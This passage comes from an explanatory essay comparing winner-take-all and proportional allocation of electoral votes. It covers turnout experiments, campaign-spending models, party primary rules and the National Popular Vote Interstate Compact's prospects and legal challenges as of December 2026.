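The experiment also doesn't test the winner-take-all dilemma directly, because the experimenters chose the rules. Subjects never had to decide whether to give up winner-take-all, agree on a common rule or break an agreement. A test of the dilemma would have to let subjects choose a rule before learning their preferences, and pay them according to how the whole group fared.

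Another reason for caution is that a single vote can easily matter in a laboratory group, but almost never in a state with millions of voters. People who vote in presidential elections must have other reasons, such as duty, habit or the wish to express an opinion. The tendency to join the winning side might carry over to large elections better than the exact turnout rates.

### Small minorities can still be discouraged

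*Laboratory elections with endogenous turnout* (Kartal, 2014) offers independent evidence that proportional systems don't always get minorities to vote. Kartal compared proportional representation with majority rule and found, in theory and in the laboratory, that which system has higher turnout depends on the size of the minority. Kartal points out that earlier studies of real elections, which had mixed results, didn't control for minority size.

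When the minority was large enough, proportional representation improved its representation with very little loss of efficiency. A small minority gained much less than the theory predicted. Kartal suspects that the system's election threshold, the minimum share of the vote a party needs to win anything, discouraged members of the small minority.

Allocating electors in whole numbers creates a similar threshold. In a state with three electors, for example, supporters of a party with 10% of the vote would have little reason to turn out even under a nominally proportional rule, because rounding would leave them with no elector. Allowing fractions of electors would remove this threshold, although people might still abstain if they saw their party was far behind.

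Voting costs also affect which electoral system gives voters the highest welfare. *A comparative welfare analysis of electoral systems with endogenous turnout* (Kartal) shows that a broad class of systems produces the same welfare if everyone has the same voting cost. If costs differ between voters and the two parties are almost equally popular, majority rule does best. If costs also differ between the parties' supporters, proportional representation can do better under certain conditions. These results concern a single electorate, so they don't rank the internal rules of groups. But they show that a system that satisfies more people when everyone votes can lose that advantage when voting is costly.

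### How much unequal turnout matters

Low turnout doesn't reduce a group's weight. If half of a state's voters stay home, the state still casts all its electoral votes. But turnout can affect the decision if the two camps vote at different rates, because the internal rule uses the margin among those who voted, which then differs from the margin among all members.

Suppose 60% of a group's members prefer +1, and half of them vote, while only 30% of the other side do. Option +1 then gets 30 votes for every 12 against it, so the margin is 0.43 instead of the 0.2 it would be with equal turnout. The proportional rule gives +1 about 71% of the group's weight instead of 60%. A bandwagon effect like this pushes the proportional rule towards winner-take-all.

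The next table uses the formula for many independent groups to show how much harm this does. It assumes that all margins among members are equally likely and that turnout is the same in every group. Payoffs are shares of the highest possible payoff, before subtracting the cost of voting.

| Turnout in local majorities | Turnout in local minorities | Proportional | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
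| 40% | 40% | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.979 | 0.866 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.941 | 0.866 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.946 | 0.758 |

These turnout rates are illustrations, not results from the experiment. A bandwagon effect doesn't change the winner-take-all payoff, because the majority already receives the whole weight. It lowers the proportional payoff slowly, and only to the winner-take-all level if local minorities stop voting altogether. In the last row, minorities vote at a much higher rate than majorities, so winner-take-all sometimes gives a group's whole weight to the less popular option, while the proportional rule moves only part of it.

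Turnout in real elections also differs by age, income and education. Kawai, Toyama and Watanabe (2021) used data from the 2004 presidential election to estimate how nonvoters would have voted. Young, low-income, less-educated and minority voters were underrepresented, and all of these groups except the less educated tended to prefer Democrats. If every eligible voter had turned out, Democrats would have won a majority of the electoral votes. Neither internal rule can correct for these differences in turnout, because both use only the votes cast.

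### Why candidates once favoured the largest states

Winner-take-all also affects where candidates campaign. In *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, Brams and Davis (1974) treated the campaign as a game in which two candidates divide their resources among the states. They found that winner-take-all leads both candidates to allocate resources roughly in proportion to the 3/2 power of each state's electoral votes, so a state with four times as many electoral votes as another gets about eight times the resources.

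A simplified derivation shows where the power comes from. Suppose both candidates spend an amount x in a state with w electors and n undecided voters, and one then spends slightly more.

- The extra spending makes each undecided voter a little more likely to choose that candidate. The effect is proportional to 1/x, because extra money matters less where both sides already spend a lot.
- The candidate's expected lead rises in proportion to n/x, while the random variation in the lead is proportional to √n. The chance of carrying the state therefore rises in proportion to √n/x.
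- Carrying the state brings all w electors, so the return is proportional to w√n/x.

A candidate should move money from states where it brings a lower return to states where it brings a higher one. The best plan makes the returns equal, so spending x in each state is proportional to w√n. Since n is roughly proportional to w, spending is roughly proportional to w to the power 3/2.

Under the proportional rule, the same extra spending changes the split of the state's votes by an amount proportional to 1/x, so it moves electors in proportion to w/x. Spending would then be proportional to w. California now has 18 times as many electors as the smallest states, so it would get about 76 times their resources under the 3/2 rule and 18 times under the proportional rule.

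Brams and Davis calculated that the 3/2 rule made voters in the largest states up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest. The rule fitted the time that presidential and vice-presidential candidates spent in each state from 1960 to 1972 quite well. Richard Nixon made 228 campaign appearances in 1960, 140 in 1968 and 18 as the sitting president in 1972, but favoured large states disproportionately each time. In 1968, a simple proportional rule fitted the campaign of the third-party candidate George Wallace slightly better than the 3/2 rule did, although he and his running mate skipped nearly a third of the states.

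As a campaign strategy, the 3/2 rule is stable against small changes by an opponent but not against large ones. It also assumes that committed voters divide evenly in every state, so states differ mainly in size. That assumption became much less realistic as states began to lean more heavily towards one party.

### Close states that can decide the election

Strömberg (2008) included those leanings in the model in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*. It implies that candidates should concentrate on states that are likely to be nearly tied and to decide the national result at the same time. The predicted visits to each state correlated at 0.9 with the actual visits in both 2000 and 2004.

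An extra vote in a state is worth much only if the state is likely to be close when its electors would decide the election. California has far more electors than any other state, but a Republican would probably come close to winning it only in a national landslide. The Republican would then have won without California, so an extra vote there is worth very little. Pennsylvania has fewer electors, but it tends to be close when the whole election is close.

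Candidate visits have shifted accordingly. In a research guide for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, Strömberg (2024) reports that California received 12% of visits in 1976 and New York 10%, more than any other states. Neither received any in 2020, when Florida and Pennsylvania received the most. The inequality of visits per voter more than doubled over that period. The pandemic reduced travel in 2020, but inequality had been nearly as high in 2016, and the model predicted the same high level for 2024. According to the advocacy book Every Vote Equal, about a dozen closely divided states hosted between 91% and 100% of campaign events in each election from 2000 to 2020.

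Strömberg's guide attributes the increase in the inequality of campaign visits between states to greater political differences between states and to better polling, which lets campaigns see early which states they can ignore. Unequal weights contribute almost nothing, since visits would be about as unequal if each state's electoral votes were proportional to its number of voters. The main cause of the inequality is therefore winner-take-all.

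The guide cites an estimate that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout in heavily targeted states by 7 to 8 percentage points. Winner-take-all therefore discourages people in safe states from voting, both because their votes are unlikely to matter and because few campaigners ask for them.

The same incentives can affect how presidents govern. Studies of thousands of disaster declarations find that presidents systematically favoured battleground states after a 1988 law expanded their authority. Presidents were also more likely to start trade disputes on behalf of key industries in swing states, especially when seeking re-election. Evidence on overall federal spending is mixed, probably because Congress controls most of it. The general theorem does not cover these effects because it takes the two options as fixed, whereas the rule also changes the options if candidates adjust their policies to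 suit a few states.

### What another rule would do to campaigns

Gordon and Hartmann (2016), in *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*, fitted a model to the 2000 and 2004 elections to estimate how candidates would have advertised under a direct popular vote. In the model, campaign budgets could grow or shrink with the value of advertising. They estimated that every state would have received some advertising, and that the variation in advertising between media markets would have fallen by 66% in 2000 and 89% in 2004.

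Total spending, however, would have risen by 13% in 2000 and fallen by 54% in 2004. The 2000 popular vote was so close that candidates would have doubled their advertising outside the battleground states. In 2004, they would have cut back in the battlegrounds and spent about the same elsewhere. Spreading advertising more evenly across states can therefore come with less advertising in total. Gordon and Hartmann kept the candidates' policies fixed, although these would probably change too.

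The proportional rule should also spread campaigning if states can divide electors into fractions, because each vote gained would then shift some weight wherever it is cast. If electors must stay whole, candidates would still have reason to ignore some states. An evenly divided state with four electors would almost always split them 2–2, so campaigning there would gain candidates almost nothing, whereas in California, which has 54 electors, another elector is at stake about every 1.9 percentage points. The Maine and Nebraska rule would mainly replace battleground states with battleground districts.

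A safe state wouldn't attract much attention from campaigns if it alone adopted the proportional rule. Suppose a candidate can gain one percentage point of the vote. In California, this would improve the candidate's national lead by about one elector if the state divided its electoral votes proportionally, down to fractions. Pennsylvania gives all 19 of its electors to the winner, so winning the state instead of losing it changes the lead by 38. If the race there is even and the candidate's final share typically differs from the forecast by two points, the same gain would raise the chance of winning the state by about 20 percentage points. That is worth between seven and eight electors on average, and it requires persuading far fewer people than in California.

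If the aim is to treat voters more equally, campaigning therefore strengthens the case for a general move to the proportional rule. The turnout experiment weakens that case somewhat, but the calculations above suggest that discouraged minorities would have to be very numerous to cancel the gain Kikuchi and Koriyama found under full turnout.

Campaigning also makes it harder to find a change that benefits every state. States can gain by giving way to one another in different elections, but they can't trade candidates' time in this way, because an hour spent in one state isn't available for another. If states value visits, advertising and the policy favours that may come with them, today's battlegrounds stand to lose from any reform that spreads attention evenly. How much that loss matters depends on how long they expect to remain battlegrounds. Over 44 years, California and New York went from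 being the most visited states to receiving no visits.

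## Changing every group's rule at once

When a state gives up winner-take-all on its own, its majority loses weight and no other state has to follow. A rule that binds every group at once removes that risk. Constitutions and party organisations can impose such a rule, and American states are now trying to create one by agreement.

### Rules imposed from above

Congress came closest to requiring states to divide their electoral votes in proportion to the popular vote in 1950, with the Lodge–Gossett amendment, proposed by a Republican senator from Massachusetts and a Democratic congressman from Texas. If no candidate reached 40% of the electoral votes, a joint session of Congress would have chosen between the top two. The amendment passed the Senate by 64 votes to 27 but failed in the House (de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018, *Exploring the Effects on the Electoral College*).

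No state would have had to move first under the amendment, but the parties still had different interests in it. Miller calculates that allocating electors proportionally would have given the Democrats a large advantage at the time, because of their lopsided victories in the South.

In 1966, Delaware sued New York in the Supreme Court, arguing that winner-take-all in effect disenfranchised small states. Eleven other states joined the suit, including Pennsylvania and Florida, so small size wasn't the only reason to join. Delaware used winner-take-all itself and had no reason to stop alone, but it could ask the Court to make every state stop. The Court refused to hear the case.

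Amendments for a direct popular vote also failed. One passed the House by 338 to 70 in 1969, but a filibuster stopped it in the Senate. Another won a Senate vote by 51 to 48 in 1979, far short of two thirds. An amendment needs two thirds of each house and three quarters of the states, so a minority that expects to lose from the change can block it. Cloléry and Koriyama argue that most reform proposals have failed because the states face a prisoner's dilemma. That explains why single states rarely change their rules, but not why these amendments failed, because an amendment binds all the states at once.

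A national party can impose a rule more easily, because it decides which delegates to admit to its convention. Democratic conventions used to honour the unit rule, which let the majority of a state's delegation cast all the state's votes. The 1968 convention abolished the rule, which benefited minorities within delegations, such as supporters of the antiwar candidate Eugene McCarthy in states whose leaders backed Hubert Humphrey.

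Winner-take-all primaries continued after the unit rule ended. In 1972 George McGovern won all 271 of California's delegates with about 44% of the vote. The Democrats then banned statewide winner-take-all contests, and since 1992 they have required every state to divide its delegates proportionally among candidates with at least 15% of the vote.

The 2008 contest between Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton shows how the proportional rule changed the value of a state. Clinton won New Jersey by 59 delegates to 48, a lead of 11, while Obama won Idaho by 15 to 3, a lead of 12. Under winner-take-all, Clinton would have received all 107 of New Jersey's delegates and Obama all 18 of Idaho's. As in the model, the rule gave more weight to a lopsided vote in a small state than to a fairly close vote in a large one.

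Republican rules leave state parties more choice. In 2016, states that voted before 15 March generally had to divide their delegates, while states voting from that date could use winner-take-all. Florida and Ohio both voted on 15 March and used winner-take-all. Donald Trump took all 99 of Florida's delegates with about 46% of the vote, and John Kasich took all 66 of Ohio's with about 47%. Both large states did what the theory of two-option votes would suggest, although these contests had more than two candidates. Winner-take-all helps whoever leads a divided field, while the Democratic rule keeps trailing candidates in the race for longer.

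Germany's constitution requires each of the 16 states to cast all its votes the same way in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents state governments, so a state cannot split its votes proportionally. Each state has between three and six votes. In March 2002, two ministers from Brandenburg's coalition government gave different answers on an immigration bill. The presiding officer then asked the state's premier, who said yes, and recorded all four of Brandenburg's votes in favour. This gave the bill the 35 votes it needed out of 69. In December, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law because Brandenburg had not cast a united vote.

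Under the ruling, neither the premier nor the larger coalition party can settle a disagreement in the chamber. A state whose coalition can't agree normally abstains, and because a bill needs 35 votes in favour, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The rule therefore benefits junior coalition partners and opponents of new laws. The model's winner-take-all rule would instead give all of Brandenburg's votes to the side with more support inside the state.

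### How the interstate compact works

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact uses the same power that let each state choose winner-take-all. The law professor Robert Bennett published the idea in 2001, as did Akhil and Vikram Amar. John Koza, a computer scientist, began a campaign for it in 2006, and Maryland became the first member in 2007.

The compact works in four steps:

1. A state passes the compact as a law. For the time being, it goes on choosing electors as before.
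2. If the members hold at least 270 of the 538 electors on 20 July of an election year, the compact governs that year's election.
3. After the vote, the chief election official of each member adds up the popular vote in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and must accept other states' official counts as conclusive.
4. Every member appoints the electors of the candidate with the most votes nationwide, including members whose own voters preferred someone else.

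Let M be the number of electors the members hold and R the lead that the other states' electors give to option +1. The decision is then

d = sgn( M · sgn(national vote margin) + R )

Since M is at least 270, R is at most 268 in either direction. The first term always outweighs it, so the winner of the popular vote becomes president whatever rule the other states use. The states' unequal weights no longer affect the outcome either.

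An agreement to use proportional rules couldn't achieve this unless nearly every state joined. Suppose members with 283 electors divided them proportionally, and one candidate led by 51% to 49% in those states. That candidate would gain a lead of fewer than six electors. One nonmember with six electors, such as Utah or Kansas, could cancel that lead by using winner-take-all. The compact avoids this problem because its members give all their electors to the same candidate.

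#### Why the trigger matters

Cloléry and Koriyama describe the compact as an attempt to supply the coordination that the states lack. Each state might gain if all changed their rules together, but none has a guarantee that the others will follow. The compact provides that guarantee by taking effect only when its members hold 270 electors, enough to decide the election. A state that joins early keeps its old rule until then, so it never has to change its rule alone, as Colorado's Amendment 36 proposed to do in 2004.

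The condition also reduces the temptation to leave. In the three-group example, a group that secretly broke the agreement could control every vote. A state that leaves the compact before the deadline can't gain that power by keeping winner-take-all while the others give it up. If the remaining members hold 270 electors, the popular vote still decides, and the departing state's own rule has no effect. If they hold fewer, every state goes back to its old rule.

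In 2013, Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour proposed a version without the condition, in which a state would follow the national popular vote as soon as it passed the law. They argued that this would have helped 41 states that the 2012 campaigns neglected. De Mouzon and colleagues reply that a state can only lose by doing this alone, because its electors can change the result only by going to the candidate most of its own voters opposed. Brams and Kilgour measured the state's relative voting power, which does rise, but more power isn't a benefit if it brings worse results.

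The condition matters even more given the current members. If they had followed the national vote without waiting for 270 electors, they would have moved one elector to Hillary Clinton in 2016, from Maine's second district, and she would still have lost. In 2024 they would have moved 221 electors from Kamala Harris to Trump. Since the members nearly always vote Democratic, a version that took effect immediately could hardly ever help a Democrat, but it could help a Republican who won the popular vote and was losing among electors.

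### The compact in December 2026

Eighteen states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electors between them, have joined, according to National Popular Vote, the group behind the campaign. Virginia, with 13 electors, is the most recent. No state that had joined by 2018 has left. Colorado came closest to leaving in 2020, when opponents forced a referendum, but about 52% of voters chose to stay in. In 2004, nearly two thirds had rejected proportional electors for Colorado alone. The state had become much more Democratic by 2020, which may explain part of the difference, but voters also had less reason to fear a change that would start only when enough other states took part.

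In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of the governorship and both legislative chambers in Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. These states have 61 electors, which would bring the total to 283, as Pantazi (2026) reports in *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028*.

| State | Electors | Total if the other four join |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 264 |
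| Michigan | 15 | 268 |
| Arizona | 11 | 272 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 273 |
| Nevada | 6 | 277 |

The compact can therefore do without any one of the three smaller states, but it needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan unless a state outside the five joins. The deadline for the next presidential election is 20 July 2028.

Nevada's governor-elect, Aaron Ford, has said he would sign the compact. The Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias says in *A national popular vote is within reach for 2028* that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, are open to it. Arizona's Katie Hobbs and Michigan's governor-elect, Jocelyn Benson, had taken no public position since the election, although Hobbs co-sponsored a similar bill as a state senator in 2016. Democratic control doesn't guarantee that a state will join. Democrats controlled Michigan's government in 2023 and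 2024 but didn't enact the compact, and a Democratic governor of Nevada vetoed it in 2019.

Republicans have sometimes supported the idea. The Republican-controlled Senates of Oklahoma and New York passed it, and so did the Republican-controlled Arizona House, by 40 to 16. After Trump won in 2016 while losing the popular vote, the share of Republicans who favoured a popular vote fell to 19%, from 54% in 2011, according to Gallup polls cited by de Mouzon and colleagues. Support has since recovered. In a November 2026 poll by Data for Progress, Republicans were in favour by 47% to 45%, as were 62% of all likely voters, according to *A plan to sidestep the Electoral College may fail in court* (Saksa, 2026). Elected Republicans mostly remain opposed.

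This record fits a desire for party advantage better than a wish to raise each state's average payoff. Between 2011 and 2016, the party that seemed to benefit from the existing system changed, but the states' sizes and the variability of their opinion, which determine the average payoff in the model, did not.

### When a compact helps only its members

States could also pool their electors for their own benefit. De Mouzon and colleagues compare two kinds of compact, both of which take effect as soon as their members sign. States in a regional compact give all their electors to the candidate who wins the most votes inside the compact, while states in a national compact give theirs to the candidate who wins the most votes in the whole country.

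In the 1990s Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York, proposed a regional compact in which New York and Texas would combine their votes. Together they would have been larger than California and closely contested, so neither party's candidate could have ignored them.

De Mouzon and colleagues assume two candidates and 51 states of equal size, with one elector each. They find that a regional compact is best for its members when it contains about 1.4√K of the K states, or around ten out of 51. This is the same formula Gelman found for the best size of a bloc, because a regional compact is a bloc whose members are states.

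The table gives payoffs for 51 equal states if all margins are equally likely and independent.

| Arrangement | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compact, winner-take-all everywhere | – | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Regional compact of 10 states | 0.129 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Regional compact of 26 states | 0.091 | 0 | 0.046 |
| National compact of 10 states | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
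| National compact of 26 or more states | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Ten states more than double their payoff by forming a regional compact, but the other 41 lose about two thirds of theirs, and the average payoff falls. A compact of 26 states decides every election, so voters in the other 25 have no influence.

A regional compact becomes better than no compact only when it is very large. Once its L members hold a majority, the result follows their combined margin. The total payoff is then the average size of a sum of L independent margins, which grows in proportion to √L. The popular vote is the case where all K states belong, so the compact achieves √(L/K) of the popular vote's payoff. If votes are coin flips, winner-take-all without a compact achieves about 80%. The two are equal when

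√(L/K) = 0.80, so L/K = 0.64

This is the threshold that de Mouzon and colleagues report, 64% of the states, and it depends on how opinion varies. If all margins are equally likely, as in the table, winner-take-all achieves 87% of the popular vote's payoff, and a regional compact would need 75% of the states to do as well.

National compacts help outsiders as well as members, because outsiders in effect vote twice, once for their own state's electors and once in the national count that directs the compact's electors. De Mouzon and colleagues were surprised by how few members a compact needs for nearly all the possible gain. In the table, ten members are enough. The other 41 states are within ten electors of an even split about 88% of the time, and the compact then gives victory to the popular-vote winner. When the other states are less evenly split, the candidate they favour has nearly always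 won the popular vote too.

But ten states that cared only about themselves would choose the regional kind, since it benefits them twice as much. The members of the interstate compact could turn it into that kind by rewriting its text. Sean Parnell, who lobbies against the compact, wrote in 2014 that its counting of votes from nonmember states is "basically a courtesy". With 283 electors, the members could count only their own votes and settle every election among themselves. They would have no incentive not to, although the change would be much harder to defend in public or in court.

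The real compact also differs from the model in that its members lean the same way. The gain in the table comes from large majorities in some states outweighing narrow opposing majorities in others. If opinion in the ten states always moved together, joining them would bring little of that gain.

### What small states and swing states would give up

The popular vote doesn't necessarily benefit every state. In the imaginary union of three states, it nearly eliminated Wyoming's influence. With 51 jurisdictions, the loss is less extreme but still large for the smallest. In a rough calculation that uses states' 2020 populations and assumes all margins are equally likely and independent, Vermont's payoff would fall from 0.011 under winner-take-all to about 0.004 under the popular vote. Nevada's would fall by about 10%, Wisconsin's would hardly change, and Arizona's, Michigan's and Pennsylvania's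 would rise by 10% to 20%.

Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island and Hawaii have all joined anyway. Their voters may think equal votes are fairer, or they may expect the popular vote to help the Democratic candidates they usually support. The model leaves out both considerations. The loss is also tiny in absolute terms, since Vermonters would get the president they prefer in three or four fewer elections out of a thousand.

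Governor Steve Sisolak, who vetoed Nevada's bill in 2019, said it could "diminish the role of smaller states like Nevada". Rahmanan (2026), in *America's swing states face a King Lear dilemma*, points out that Nevada owed its influence to close elections. Seven battleground states hosted 94% of in-person campaign events between the party conventions and Election Day in 2024, according to the reform group FairVote. Vermont has half as many electors as Nevada, but its small size brought it no such attention.

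Swing states therefore have more campaign attention to lose than small safe states do, and the compact now depends on them. Shapiro says that Pennsylvania can still "play a massive role" under a popular vote. The state has about 4% of the nation's people, which is enough to attract candidates but not to keep all the attention it gets now. Its best reason to join may be that battleground status doesn't last, and the compact would protect it from neglect if it lost that status.

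Supporters appeal to the safe states of both parties. Patrick Rosenstiel, a Republican consultant to the campaign, argues that candidates would have to seek votes everywhere and notes that turnout in 2024 was 11% higher in swing states. The main reservation, according to Rahmanan, is that candidates might concentrate on dense areas or wherever extra votes cost least.

### Would the members keep their promises?

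The trigger protects a state until the election, but members are tempted to defect again on election night. Suppose the Republican wins the national popular vote, but the Democrat would win if each state followed its own voters. Democratic officials in member states would have to appoint the electors who make the Republican president. Miller warned in 2012 that members would have the strongest reason to defect in these cases, as de Mouzon and colleagues note.

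The compact deals with this by delaying late withdrawals. If a state withdraws in the last six months of a presidential term, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the next president's inauguration (Bauer 2026, *A "Political Earthquake"?*). A state that dislikes the polls or the result therefore can't lawfully withdraw after 20 July in time to affect that election.

National Popular Vote also answers the objection that a governor might ignore the compact. Once a state passes it, the compact is that state's law for appointing electors, and governors have no more right to disregard it than to disregard winner-take-all today. The federal Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 requires each governor to certify electors under the state law in force before Election Day. If a governor refuses, a candidate can sue before a special panel of three federal judges, which can order a corrected certificate.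 The act also speeds up any appeal so that the Supreme Court can rule before the electors meet.

This is a good answer to defiance by a single official, but a less complete one if a legislature repeals the compact between July and Election Day, because the state's law would then have changed in time. The other members would have to persuade a court that the withdrawal clause binds the legislature as a contract. National Popular Vote says that it does. But Elias defends the compact's constitutionality partly by arguing that it may not be a true "agreement or compact", since each state merely passes its own law. Treating the compact as a set of separate laws makes it easier to defend without the consent of Congress, but harder to enforce against a member that withdraws.

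One defection wouldn't necessarily change who becomes president. The popular-vote winner would usually also carry some nonmember states, and could still win if a few members defected. But if the compact held only slightly more than 270 electors and the popular-vote winner had carried few states outside it, a single large member could change the result by defecting.

### Who has won the popular vote?

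No official body currently declares a winner of the national popular vote. Under the compact, each member's election officials would have to declare one from the other states' certified counts. Nonmembers would have no duty to help beyond what federal law requires, and the compact can't order them to hold a recount. Bauer reports that Akhil Amar, one of the idea's originators, has acknowledged that hostile states could refuse to hold proper recounts in a very close race. Amar now fears that the lack of clear procedures could lead to a constitutional crisis.

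Parnell has argued that a state could defeat the compact by withholding its vote totals until after the electors meet. National Popular Vote replies that the 2022 law requires a certificate showing each candidate's votes at least six days before that meeting, and that a candidate can enforce this in court. It adds that a governor who could block certification would be more dangerous under the present system. In 17 presidential elections, a single state supplied the winner's entire lead in electors, but this happened with the popular-vote lead in only six.

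The compact would probably make disputed elections rarer but the worst of them harder to resolve. A national popular vote is less likely than the vote in a decisive state to come down to a few hundred ballots, as Florida's did in 2000. If the national vote were that close, the dispute could involve recounts in every county in the country, and the compact has no procedure of its own for settling it.

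Ranked ballots create another difficulty, which Olson (2026) raises in *The "Compact" To Bypass The Electoral College Is Too Clever By Half*. Some states let voters rank the candidates, then eliminate the weakest and transfer their supporters' votes to later choices. Suppose candidate A leads B by 400,000 votes to 380,000 in such a state, and 40,000 people vote for C. After C's elimination, 10,000 of those votes go to A, 25,000 to B and 5,000 to nobody. A's lead in the state falls from 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the last. If A leads nationally by less than 15,000 when the state's first-round totals are used, B leads when its last-round totals are used, so the choice of round decides the presidency.

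A candidate can also win the compact's count with less than half of the vote. The political scientists Darin DeWitt and Thomas Schwartz included this among 24 criticisms of the compact in 2016. They noted that votes can be turned into a winner in many ways, and that the compact picks the candidate with the most votes even if a majority prefers someone else. They predicted "a procedural calamity in pursuit of quixotic goals", with electors breaking their pledges, nationwide recounts and vote manipulation. Koza published a reply to all 24 points the same year.

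The objection about majorities is weaker as a defence of the current system, because nearly every state also gives its electors to whoever has the most votes, majority or not. Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992 with 43% of the popular vote. Bauer argues that Clinton's 370 electoral votes gave him a broader claim to have won, whereas the compact would make the popular vote the only measure of victory. The economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen call the compact the most promising way to replace the Electoral College, but would revise it so that the members' electors go to the winner under majority rule. Voters across the country would then have to rank the candidates or vote in a second round, and the members can't impose either on other states.

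### The constitutional dispute

No court has yet ruled on whether the compact is valid, and Elias expects Republicans to sue if it reaches 270 electors. Supporters first cite each legislature's power to decide how its state appoints electors. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *McPherson v. Blacker*, after Michigan decided to choose its electors by district. In 2020 the Court also ruled, without dissent, that a state may penalise electors who break their pledges. Wegman (2026), in *The Supreme Court Tees Up Electoral College Reform*, argues that more than a century of nearly unanimous decisions has prepared the way for the compact.

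Those cases concerned states acting separately. The Constitution also forbids a state to "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State" without Congress's consent. Elias argues that the Supreme Court has applied this clause only to agreements that intrude on federal supremacy, and that the federal government has no role in choosing how states appoint electors. The law professor Derek Muller argues that the compact needs Congress's consent.

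Nonmember states also have a plausible complaint, because once the compact has at least 270 electors, their own electors could never again change the result. Their citizens would still have an equal vote in the national count, so the loss falls on the states as units, not on their voters. Which loss matters legally depends on whether the clause protects other states from such agreements or only the federal government.

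Olson lists further grounds for a challenge. Some state constitutions may not allow votes from other states to determine a state's electors. Voters could also claim unequal treatment, because the compact would add together votes from states with different rules on who may vote and how. Bauer, a critic of the compact, doubts that the Supreme Court would uphold it, and Elias, who supports it, says the Court's ruling is hard to predict.

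Congress could settle the question of consent, but not the others. Elias suggests that a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but no presidential signature, might be enough. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Olson thinks consent would probably require an ordinary law. In that case, undisputed consent before the 2028 election would need either Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
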